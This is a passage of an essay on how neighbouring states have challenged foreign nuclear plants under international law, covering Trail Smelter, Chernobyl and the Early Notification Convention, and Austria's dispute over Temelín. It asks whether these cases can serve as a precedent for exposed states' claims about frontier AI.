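# Neighbouring states' challenges to foreign nuclear plants as a precedent for claims about AI risk

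## What an exposed state can ask of its neighbour

Governments license nuclear plants under their own law and answer for them to their own voters, but fallout from a severe accident can reach other countries. An exposed state is one that could suffer serious harm from an activity in another state's territory but has no vote on the licence and no inspector at the site. The state of origin, where the activity takes place, gets the electricity and the jobs but carries only part of the risk.

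Three European cases show what exposed states have obtained when they complained. After a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that may affect other states. Austria spent years contesting two Czech reactors at Temelín. Ireland took Britain before international tribunals over a plutonium fuel factory at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea.

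These disputes can also be the basis for an argument about artificial intelligence. States have a recognised interest in foreign hazards that could reach them, and nuclear practice turned that interest into rights. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, released or not) is relevantly similar to a nuclear plant, because a few countries host it, an accident could do damage far beyond them, and other countries have no say in how developers build it. The argument concludes that exposed states have comparable rights over frontier AI built elsewhere. The strength of this argument depends on what "rights" means in the premise about nuclear practice. The word covers both a right to be telephoned after an accident and a right to have a plant closed, and evidence that states have the first right doesn't show that they have the second.

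*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a similar claim on different grounds. It argues that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, based on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay when harm could be serious or irreversible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) does draw on nuclear law, along with vaccine compensation and financial regulation, but mainly to address who should pay after AI has done damage.

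### Reactors, reprocessing and MOX fuel

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that split further nuclei, and operators keep this chain reaction steady with control rods that absorb neutrons. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat away to make steam for the turbines. The fragments of the split nuclei are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and still around 1 per cent some hours later, so a reactor that loses its cooling can melt its fuel even when it is switched off. How much radioactive material then reaches neighbouring states depends largely on the wind and on the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

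Used fuel is mostly uranium, with roughly 1 per cent plutonium formed in the reactor. Reprocessing recovers both. Workers chop up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate the uranium and plutonium from the rest, which remains as hot, highly radioactive liquid waste. The process also produces weakly radioactive effluent, which at Sellafield goes into the Irish Sea. A mixed oxide (MOX) plant blends the recovered plutonium, as an oxide, with uranium oxide and presses the powder into new fuel pellets.

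A factory that makes MOX fuel, a mix of plutonium and uranium oxides, has no chain reaction and discharges little itself. A neighbour may still object because plutonium is dangerous to inhale and usable in weapons, the fuel may travel by sea, and a market for MOX gives the operator a reason to keep reprocessing spent fuel.

### The no-harm rule

The legal basis for such objections is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take care that activities in its territory do not seriously damage other states. The rule goes back to a dispute over a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into the state of Washington. Under a convention of 1935, Canada paid $350,000 for the damage before 1932, and the two governments left the later damage and the smelter's future to three arbitrators.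 In their final award, in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they followed the United States Supreme Court's judgments in disputes between American states. When sulphur fumes from Tennessee were killing forests in Georgia, the court called Georgia's demand for clean air fair and reasonable. But it refused New York's request to stop a New Jersey sewage scheme, because equally reliable experts disagreed about what the sewage would do. A state that fears a reactor accident seems closer to New York's position than to Georgia's, because it complains of a possible harm and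 experts dispute how likely that harm is.

The Trail Smelter arbitrators also cited a Swiss case about a shooting range. The canton of Solothurn had won an injunction against a range in neighbouring Aargau that endangered Solothurn's territory. Aargau then planned safety improvements, and the Swiss court allowed shooting to resume once they were complete. The court thought a demand to abolish all danger went too far, and that Aargau owed no more precautions near the border than in its own interior. On that reasoning, a neighbour can ask for the protection that the host's own citizens get, but not for zero risk. The arbitrators let the smelter stay open and, after more than two years of trials, imposed a permanent regime of controls on its operation.

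The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, recognised a duty to warn in a very different dispute, the *Corfu Channel case* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 people by Britain's count. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible. It reasoned that the minelaying could not have gone unnoticed by Albanian lookouts, and that the authorities had almost two hours to warn the ships between sighting them and the first explosion. The Court based the duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

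The Court also made proof easier. Because a state has exclusive control of its own territory, a foreign victim can seldom get direct evidence, so the judges allowed such victims "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided the inferences left no reasonable doubt. This matters for nuclear plants because the operator and its regulator hold most of the documents. But the victim may not act unilaterally in the other state's territory. According to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the Court found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept the mines three weeks later.

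Unlike a secret minefield in a shipping channel, a power station is a lawful activity, and the state that hosts it has rights of its own. Principle 21 of the United Nations' *Stockholm Declaration* (1972) gives states a "sovereign right" to use their own resources under environmental policies they set themselves, but it also makes them responsible for keeping activities under their control from damaging the environment of other states. The sovereign right covers the choice of an energy supply, which the European Union's members later wrote explicitly into their treaties. Six months after Stockholm, the United Nations General Assembly, in resolution 2995 (1972), called for the exchange of technical data about projects that might harm a neighbour, but added that this did not entitle the neighbour to "delay or impede" them.

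A decade later, it was still unclear how the two halves fit together. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts how the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, struggled with the question before its work led to articles on the subject in 2001. Its rapporteur Robert Quentin-Baxter concluded in 1983 that no simple formula could reconcile one state's freedom to act with another's freedom from harm. The one constant he found in what states did was that a state owes others a duty to contain a danger arising in its territory, if possible on terms agreed with them.

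### Due diligence

That duty requires due diligence, meaning reasonable effort in proportion to the risk, but not a guarantee that harm will be prevented. The International Court of Justice set out this standard in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state has to pass adequate laws and enforce them against public and private operators, seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, assess risky projects in advance, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. More probable or more serious harm calls for more care, and a rich, technically capable state has to do more than a poor one. A state may not ignore plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain.

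So if a reactor fails even though a competent regulator did everything reasonable, the state of origin has not broken the rule, however bad the fallout. The entry *Transboundary harm* in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, however, derives liability without fault from the same customary duty. The Court has not gone that far. In the climate opinion, it left open only the possibility that forms of strict liability for hazardous acts are developing.

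An exposed state's options are less clear when a badly supervised reactor has not yet failed. According to Pemmaraju, Quentin-Baxter's successor, Julio Barbosa, would have allowed redress only after the lack of care had caused harm. The Court has since tied the duty of prevention to risk, which gives a neighbour grounds to complain before harm occurs.

### Why both states must agree to a court

A right under this rule does not give an exposed state a court in which to enforce it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) lists four ways they can consent. The two can sign a special agreement for one case, as the United States and Canada did when they set up their own tribunal for the Trail dispute. A state can accept the Court's authority after another has filed a case against it. Both may belong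 to a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court, or both may have made general declarations accepting its jurisdiction in advance.

The declarations are less useful than they seem. Only 74 of the 193 UN members have one, and 58 of those 74 have attached at least one substantive reservation. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one, and Penny doubts that it still compels Britain to do anything. A government can also withdraw its consent just before it does something its neighbours might sue over. In 1970 Canada legislated against pollution in its Arctic waters and excluded disputes about marine pollution control off its coasts from its declaration. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau explained that Canada would not litigate vital issues where the law was inadequate or did not exist.

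The remaining basis for jurisdiction is a treaty. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, note the greater role of treaty-based jurisdiction in the Court's work. But a treaty's jurisdiction clause usually covers only disputes about that treaty. Ireland could sue Britain over Sellafield under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which includes compulsory dispute settlement, but it had to present its complaint about nuclear danger as a dispute about the sea.

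### What counts as a precedent

In English and American law, a higher court's ruling can bind lower courts. International law has little binding precedent of this kind. A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to that case, and a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Customary rules such as the no-harm rule apply more widely, but a practice becomes custom only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*.

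A court's reasoning can also persuade where it does not bind. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* reports that many states generally see the Court's opinions as authoritative. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), makes the same point about that opinion, which is not binding. The Trail Smelter arbitrators did not have to follow the American judgments either, but they found the analogy good. A future tribunal could likewise apply the reasoning of a nuclear case to another technology if it thought the facts close enough.

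State practice without *opinio juris* shows only what is politically possible. Suppose a government accepts extra safety work on a reactor because it needs its neighbour's vote on another matter. Other exposed states learn that they could obtain such a concession, but not that they have a legal right to it. This is the usual case if Quentin-Baxter was right, in the passage Pemmaraju quotes, that states mostly reach a settlement by setting aside the question of what their rights are. Such a bargain may protect the neighbour very well but provide almost no legal precedent.

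### The seven demands

An exposed state may ask for seven things, which the table lists roughly by how much they restrict the state of origin.

| Demand | What the state of origin has to do | What it still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an accident | Report an accident promptly | Everything up to the accident |
| Information | Hand over technical data about the plant | Whether and how to build and run it |
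| Impact assessment | Study the effects on other states before authorising the project, and take their comments | The decision, once it has considered the comments |
| Consultation | Discuss the project in good faith | The decision, if the talks fail |
| Safety commitments | Change the design, equipment or operation as promised | Whether to run the plant |
| Halt or closure | Stop building or operating, for a time or for good | How to replace the plant |
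| Compensation | Pay for harm that has occurred | Whether to carry on |

Warning, information, assessment and consultation are procedural rights, so the neighbour can insist on being heard but not on a particular outcome. These rights can still be valuable. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty that requires transboundary impact assessment for nuclear reactors and other projects, a government must open its plans to foreign comment before it authorises them. Compensation does not fit well in this order of demands, because a payment does not stop anyone from operating, though the prospect of a large bill may make an operator more careful.

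An exposed state may want a court to stop a plant from starting up while the judges deliberate. Courts can do this through provisional measures, which are binding interim orders made before they decide a case. The cases behind the Trail Smelter award include outright prohibitions: the Supreme Court stopped New York City from dumping sewage at sea, and the Swiss court barred Aargau's marksmen from their range until it was safer. But both courts sat inside a federation and had standing authority over the two sides, whereas the Trail arbitrators had only the powers that Canada and the United States had given them.

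## Chernobyl and the duty to warn, 1986

Early on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Thirty-seven years earlier, the Corfu Channel judgment had recognised a duty to warn other states of a known danger, but no worldwide treaty yet applied that duty to nuclear accidents. The Soviet government did not warn the countries downwind, which learned of the accident two days later from their own instruments. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty meant to prevent another such failure to warn.

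### The hours before Moscow's statement

At first, Moscow's leaders did not understand the accident themselves. The first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, stated that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave the nearby city of Pripyat. The report appears in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a document collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A government commission flew to the site later that day and found the situation much worse, and the authorities then evacuated the city.

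The full Politburo first discussed the accident on 28 April, and the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) gives the minutes in translation. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, said the explosion had happened at 1:30 a.m. on 26 April and the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, said the cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, on 27 April. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's leader, wanted to issue a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested sending special information to "our friends", because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. The minutes record no proposal to warn Sweden, Finland or any other country outside the Soviet bloc.

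By then Sweden was already investigating. That Monday morning, radiation monitors sounded at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Baltic coast, because workers had picked up contamination from the open ground between the buildings. The Kyiv Post puts the first alarm just before 7 a.m., while Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear archive, puts it at 9 a.m. The managers suspected their own reactors and, according to the Kyiv Post, sent about 800 people away.

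The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that the institute heard about the high readings at Forsmark at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency team half an hour later. The reactor buildings and chimneys at Forsmark showed nothing abnormal, but a research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast also had high readings, as did Finland and Denmark. At 12:15 the institute's colleagues in defence research heard of the presumed release. They ran a network of very sensitive air samplers, built to check other countries' compliance with nuclear test bans, and they analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive isotopes on it pointed to a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which excluded every Swedish reactor and left five candidate sites in the Soviet Union,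 including Chernobyl.

The defence researchers reported this at about 1 p.m., or 3 p.m. in Moscow. Time magazine reported that Soviet officials maintained for six hours that nothing untoward had happened, until a newsreader on Moscow television read out a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. By Dolgikh's timing, the explosion had happened 67 and a half hours earlier. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986), by a news agency correspondent in Moscow, called the acknowledgement "unprecedented". The statement mentioned a damaged reactor, people affected and a government commission, but not when the accident had happened, how much radioactive material had escaped or where the wind was taking it.

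### What the delay cost

Sweden could work so quickly because it had kept equipment from the era of weapons testing. Besides the air samplers, it had 25 permanent stations that recorded gamma radiation continuously, and air force jets that could carry filters under their wings. A state with such instruments does not depend entirely on its neighbour's honesty. Some of the gamma stations had begun to register the cloud on 27 April, but the institute did not start collecting their data systematically until the 28th, after the alarm at Forsmark. Sweden might have gained most of a day if someone had been watching those readings.

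Monitoring also has limits that better equipment would not remove. The Swedes could tell that a reactor had failed somewhere to the south-east, but not which of five sites was involved, whether the fire was still burning or how much more material would follow. Only the Soviet government knew this, and a neighbour needs that information to decide how long to keep people indoors or cows off the grass.

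The delay did fairly little measurable harm in Sweden. Early warning matters most for iodine-131, a short-lived isotope that passes quickly from grass to cows to milk and collects in the human thyroid. Outdoor grazing had only just begun in the south, and farmers kept their cows in the sheds where contamination of the grass exceeded the limits. Iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the limit, and the authorities never considered iodine tablets necessary. Sweden spent a morning suspecting its own power stations, and a warning on 27 April would mainly have prevented that. The delay could have done more harm in countries closer to Chernobyl or further into the grazing season.

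A warning from Moscow would not have prevented most of the lasting damage, which came from caesium-137 that rain washed out of the cloud. Around Gävle and Sundsvall, caesium-137 deposits were more than 100 times the average left by all past weapons tests. Many reindeer slaughtered in the worst areas contained over 30 times the permitted concentration, which threatened the main livelihood of the Sami (the report calls them Lapps).

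### Five months to a treaty

On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, decided to convene experts to draft two treaties, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch chairman. The Soviet Union, Austria, Czechoslovakia, Ireland and Britain all took part. The experts adopted both texts by consensus, although some recorded reservations. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October.

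The experts had earlier work to build on. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 article in the IAEA's magazine, notes that the agency had issued guidelines in 1985 on reportable events and on exchanging information about releases that cross borders. Several pairs of European states had also signed notification agreements since 1977. The main novelty of the two conventions was therefore to make such practice binding on any state that joined. They then became models themselves. UNEP proposed similar treaties for chemical accidents, and recent proposals would require notice of AI incidents.

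The Soviet Union had several reasons to agree. Its secrecy had failed, as Dobrynin had predicted, and this had damaged its reputation. In a memo held by the National Security Archive, an American official called the Soviet handling of Chernobyl a "PR fiasco". The leaders of seven industrialised countries had asked for information on the cause and encouraged wider IAEA guidelines on sharing it. Gorbachev had also begun to present himself as a supporter of openness, and in a televised speech on 14 May he proposed an international system of prompt warning. According to notes in the same archive, he insisted in the Politburo on informing the West and the socialist countries, especially the latter because they used Soviet-supplied reactors.

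A duty to warn after an accident was also a lighter burden on the Soviet Union than other obligations would have been. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020), a second volume of documents, reports that on 3 July the head of the Soviet investigation told the Politburo that reactors of the Chernobyl type were "potentially dangerous". The drafting in Vienna began 18 days later. A treaty that obliged states to disclose design faults, or let neighbours demand improvements, would have affected the other reactors of this type that the Soviet Union was still running, but the notification treaty did not. The Soviet Union ratified it on 23 December 1986, earlier than most other signatories.

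### The treaty's terms

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the treaty's seventeen short articles. Article 1 covers accidents at any nuclear reactor "wherever located", at fuel-cycle and waste facilities, during the transport and storage of fuel or waste, and in work with radioisotopes, including those that power spacecraft. This list includes both the Temelín reactors and the Sellafield MOX plant.

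An accident at a listed facility triggers the duty only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The words "may" and "could" mean that a government should not wait until fallout has landed abroad. But the treaty does not define significance, and the state of origin makes the first judgement, perhaps while its own information is as wrong as the Politburo's was on 26 April. Had the convention been in force, the Soviet Union might have had an excuse for its silence on the first day, but not on 27 April, when the cloud was over Vilnius and moving on.

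Article 2 requires the state of origin to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that is or may be physically affected, giving the accident's nature, time and exact location. It can notify those states directly or through the agency. It must then promptly send the information they need to limit the consequences. Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the notice on to all parties, its own member states and any other state at risk, so a country can receive a warning without having joined the treaty.

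Article 5 lists the data, and most of the items answer questions that the Swedes could not settle on 28 April. They include:

- the facility involved, the assumed or established cause and the likely development of the accident
- the composition, quantity and effective height of the release
- weather and water conditions, current and forecast
- results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

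The state of origin has to supply only the information "then available" to it, with updates at suitable intervals. Recipients cannot freely use information it gives in confidence. Under Article 6, it should also respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable", to an affected state's requests for further information or consultation. These consultations are about limiting the radiological consequences in the affected state, and they do not give a neighbour a forum to discuss whether the plant should run.

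Two articles deal with preparation. Article 7 requires every party to name a point of contact that is available at all times, so that a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Under Article 8, a state that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can ask the IAEA whether it could set up a suitable radiation monitoring system, and the IAEA must investigate. The drafters evidently thought that a state with no promise of warning from its neighbour needed its own instruments.

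### Weapons accidents and disputes

Article 1's list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 covers them only indirectly, by providing that states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records governments' responses to this when they joined. India complained of "serious and inherent defects" because the treaty did not oblige nuclear-weapon states to report accidents with weapons or weapon tests. It ratified anyway, relying on assurances by the five recognised nuclear powers that they would report all accidents. Britain stated in writing that it would in practice notify the IAEA and affected states of a military accident with the same consequences as one covered by the treaty. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected to the treaty's threshold for notification and wanted states to report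 every accident, even one with purely domestic effects.

Article 9 invites states to consider making their own agreements on the subject. Two neighbours can agree on details that more than a hundred governments would not accept together. Ireland and Britain concluded a notification agreement in 2004. Article 10 leaves existing and later agreements on the same matters intact.

Under Article 11, states consent to let either party take a dispute about the convention to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice if they cannot settle it within a year. But a state may reject one or both procedures when it joins, and other parties are then not bound by them in disputes with that state. Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show that 37 parties have rejected or limited compulsory settlement, including the United States, China, France and Russia, which together run more than half of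 the world's power reactors. In its 1986 declaration, the Soviet Union insisted that all parties must agree in each individual case.

Britain, Ireland, Austria and the Czech Republic made no such declaration. Ireland could therefore take Britain to court for failing to report an accident at Sellafield, but could not use this treaty to challenge the plant's operation.

The remaining articles helped the treaty take effect quickly by requiring the consent of only three states and letting governments apply it provisionally before ratifying. A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice.

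### What the treaty omits

The convention does not define a significant release by becquerels or radiation dose, and it sets no deadline in hours. "Forthwith" is a strict word, but a government that needs half a day to understand an accident can argue that it complied. Numbers would have made breaches easier to prove, but they would have been difficult to agree on within a month, since the same release can be harmless or serious depending on wind, rain and distance to the border.

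The convention also sets no penalty for failing to notify. The IAEA receives and forwards notices, but the convention gives it no power to inspect a suspected site or to declare that a state has broken the rules. All the duties towards a neighbour begin with an accident, so an exposed state is not told about a weak design or a near miss that released no radiation, and it has no say over how the operator runs the plant. Cameron (1988) concluded that the notification and assistance conventions were a considerable achievement but also showed how determined states were to keep nuclear matters under national control.

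These omissions help explain why so many states joined. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, made up of 132 states and four international organisations, including the World Health Organization. Thirty-one of the states have at least one operating nuclear power plant. Uzbekistan acceded on 14 April 2025 and rejected both procedures for settling disputes. Kyrgyzstan followed on 17 September without reservations, and the treaty entered into force for it a month later. North Korea signed in 1986 and said it would apply the convention provisionally, but it has never ratified it.

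### Fukushima, ruthenium-106 and Zaporizhzhia

Japan gave notice much faster than the Soviet Union had. An earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the afternoon of 11 March 2011, and Japan told the IAEA that day that the plant was on heightened alert. The first hydrogen explosion came the next afternoon, so other countries knew of the emergency before the largest releases. Japan took longer to assess the accident's severity, rating it level 5 on the seven-level international scale on 18 March and raising it to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, only on 12 April.

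The later discharges into the sea caused more friction. On 4 April the operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of weakly radioactive water to make room for more dangerous water, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. In a report to the IAEA that June, the Japanese government acknowledged that it had not given neighbours sufficient advance notice. It is less clear whether the convention required notice, because that depended on whether the diluted water could significantly affect another country.

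In early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that forms in nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a cause, and none reported one. In November, France's radiation safety institute traced the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals and estimated that the release happened in the last week of September. Russia's weather service then published high readings from the southern Urals, near the Mayak reprocessing complex. The state nuclear company denied any accident there, and no government gave notice under the convention.

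As in 1986, Europe learned of the release from its own monitors, but this time no government admitted to it. The treaty does not define the "radiological safety significance" that triggers the duty to notify, and the concentrations that reached the rest of Europe were too low to endanger health. Even a government that admitted the release could therefore have argued that it had no such significance abroad. Another state would have had trouble getting a ruling on that argument, because Russia still rejects compulsory settlement of disputes under the treaty.

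The duty to notify does not cover an attack on a nuclear plant that leads to no release and makes none likely. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, on 4 March 2022 after fighting that set a training building on fire. Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA the same day that radiation levels had not changed. IAEA staff have been stationed at the plant since September 2022 and publish their findings, and a digest by the environmental group Bellona (2025) lists their inspections and new military threats in June and July 2025. Other countries have therefore received a good deal of information about Zaporizhzhia.

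If a serious release became likely, it would be unclear who had to report it. The convention applies to facilities of a state party or of persons "under its jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over Zaporizhzhia, but Russia physically controls it. Both are parties to the convention, so the prudent reading is that both must give notice. However, both have rejected its procedures for settling disputes. Other governments have not relied on the treaty alone. *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, an account of a review under a separate treaty on reactor safety, reports that some states were updating their emergency plans for cross-border effects because of the war, and that the parties to that treaty also referred to the Early Notification Convention.

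### Why no state claimed compensation

No government brought a compensation claim against the Soviet Union for Chernobyl, though some, including Britain's, reserved the right to do so. Several countries instead paid their own farmers and herders from public funds.

A claimant would first have needed a treaty. Watanabe describes the two that existed for nuclear damage, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both require the operator of an installation to compensate victims up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault, with insurance to cover the payments. The Soviet Union belonged to neither. Even if it had joined the Vienna Convention, this might not have helped Sweden much, because Sweden belonged to the Paris Convention and nothing yet linked the two. Both treaties also cover only the operator's liability for harm to individuals and their property, not what one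 state owes another.

The only remaining basis for a claim was the no-harm rule, but no court could apply it because the Soviet Union had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Early Notification Convention was adopted only after the accident and contains nothing on compensation.

If Sweden had found a court to hear its claim, its easiest case would have been the failure to warn. The Politburo knew on 28 April that the cloud had been over Vilnius the day before, and in the Corfu Channel case Albania had been held responsible for a much shorter silence. But Sweden could have recovered only the losses that a prompt warning would have avoided, and most of its losses came from caesium that would have fallen even with a warning. To recover those, it would have had to show that the Soviet Union had failed to take reasonable care over the reactor. The evidence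 for that was in the Politburo's discussion of July 1986, which stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Soviet Union could also have disputed the amount. Much of Sweden's loss was food that people could not sell because it exceeded Swedish radiation limits. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection admitted that it had chosen its countermeasures by common sense, rules of thumb and very rough comparisons of costs and benefits, because it had no time for anything better. This was sensible in an emergency, but Soviet lawyers could have argued that unnecessarily strict limits had caused part of the loss.

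The potential claimants also had their own reactors. Sweden had twelve, and Britain and West Germany had large nuclear programmes. A ruling that a state must pay for all fallout from its territory, even without fault, could one day have applied to them. The available record is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. In March 1987, an IAEA committee on liability made linking the Paris and Vienna conventions its immediate task and treated a global convention on state liability as a longer-term possibility.

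Chernobyl was the worst nuclear accident to that date, its source was known, and its fallout was measured across a continent. Yet the neighbouring states obtained a promise of warning about future accidents and paid for the damage themselves. No court rejected a claim over Chernobyl, so the episode doesn't show that the Soviet Union owed nothing, but an exposed state that demands compensation today cannot cite it as a precedent.

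## Austria and the Temelín reactors, 1989–2009

The 1986 treaty gave Austria a right to be told about a nuclear accident once it had begun. Austria also wanted the Czechs to give up two reactors at Temelín, in southern Bohemia, or at least to make them safer before starting them. No treaty entitled it to either, but the Czech Republic had applied to join the European Union (EU), and Austria, as a member, could block the application.

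### Why Austria objected

Austria built a nuclear reactor of its own at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, but never switched it on. In November 1978 the government held a referendum on whether to start it, and voters said no by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Žemla (2021), in *Encircled but Managing*, a thesis based on Austrian and Czechoslovak diplomatic archives, argues that the vote had more to do with rivalry between the two main parties than with ecology or economics. He finds that Austrian diplomats took little interest in Czechoslovakia's reactors before 1978, grew concerned after the vote, and rejected them outright only after Chernobyl. By the 1990s, opposition to nuclear power was close to a national consensus in Austria.

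Temelín is about 55 kilometres in a straight line from the nearest Austrian territory, near the Czech town of Nové Hrady. Accounts of the dispute give distances from 50 to 80 kilometres. The larger figures are probably road distances or distances to a particular border crossing. A moderate wind of 18 kilometres an hour would carry a radioactive release across the border in about three hours.

Austria also distrusted the design. Czechoslovakia began building Temelín in 1987 and planned four Soviet VVER-1000 reactors. Unlike the Chernobyl reactors, these use ordinary water to slow the neutrons and have a full containment. After communist rule ended in 1989, the government cut the project to two reactors, and the American firm Westinghouse won contracts to supply the fuel and digital control systems. Critics worried about joining Western electronics to Soviet-designed pipes, valves and vessels.

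Western regulators viewed Temelín more favourably. The European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) quotes an October 2000 report by WENRA, the association of western Europe's nuclear regulators. WENRA called Temelín's safety programme the most comprehensive ever applied to a VVER-1000. It expected the plant to match the reactors then running in western Europe if the Czechs resolved a few remaining issues. An IAEA mission had concluded in 1996 that combining Eastern and Western technology had improved safety.

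Better engineering could address the Austrian experts' specific complaints about pipes and valves at Temelín, but not the objection of the many Austrian voters who did not want a reactor there at all.

### Start-up and the border blockades

In the autumn of 2000, as the first reactor approached start-up, Austrian demonstrators blocked roads at the Czech border. The European Parliament sided with Austria on procedure. *Parliament calls on Prague to await results of assessment on environmental effect*, from the Brussels news service Agence Europe, reports that Parliament asked the Czechs to finish an impact assessment before starting the plant and to quickly ratify the Espoo Convention, the treaty on transboundary impact assessment. The Czech Republic had signed the convention but did not become a party until 2001.

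The operator, the largely state-owned utility ČEZ, started the chain reaction on 11 October. A few days later the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, raised the matter at an EU summit in Biarritz. According to Agence Europe's *Schuessel draws Biarritz Summit's attention to refusal of Czech authorities*, he complained that two of his letters had gone unanswered and linked the plant to the Czech application for membership, saying that a candidate had to respect EU environmental standards.

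This turned a complaint between neighbours into a question about enlargement, which concerned all fifteen members. The move had a weak point, because the EU then had no binding safety standards for reactors. When Austria raised Temelín with the other foreign ministers on 9 October, the Commission had replied that the Council's group on atomic questions would first have to study the issue and define guidelines.

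Günter Verheugen, the EU's enlargement commissioner, tried to mediate. He met the Czech foreign minister, Jan Kavan, on 18 October, while the road blocks continued. Agence Europe's *Verheugen/Kavan meeting clarifies positions on Temelin power station* (2000) describes ideas for Verheugen to pass on to Vienna but no solution. He had good reason to persist, since the dispute could delay the largest enlargement in the EU's history.

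Czech accession talks with the EU gave Austria many chances to cause delay. Negotiators divided EU law into chapters, including one on energy, and every member state had to agree before a chapter could be closed. Every member state also had to ratify the final treaty. Austria could therefore hold up the energy chapter without announcing a veto on Czech membership. Such a veto would have angered its partners and harmed its trade with a growing neighbour.

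### The Melk Protocol

On 12 December 2000 Schüssel and the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, met in the Austrian town of Melk with Verheugen present, and reached an accord after nearly seven hours of talks (RFE/RL 2000). The Czechs agreed to new safety and environmental studies and an early-warning system, and agreed not to start commercial operation of the plant until the studies were complete. In return, Austria was to ensure that the blockades ended. The Melk Protocol also provided for a hotline between the two countries, which could be used to report malfunctions too minor to fall under the Early Notification Convention.

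The restriction on commercial operation was weaker than it sounds because the accord let testing continue, and a new reactor goes through many months of tests at rising power before its owner declares it commercial. Temelín delivered its first electricity to the grid on 21 December, nine days after the meeting. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the new reviews Austria had obtained should finish in May 2001, which would have been early for commercial operation in any case.

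The protocol set up two separate procedures, although the early reports treated the studies as one package. A Czech commission, with foreign observers, was to assess the plant's environmental effects. An expert mission of Austrians, Czechs and European Commission officials, called the "trialogue", was to address technical safety.

### An impact assessment after construction

An impact assessment is most useful while a government can still move the site or choose another source of power. At Temelín, one reactor was already running and the second was nearly complete. The most important remaining alternative was the "zero option", the Austrian term for abandoning the plant and writing off its cost.

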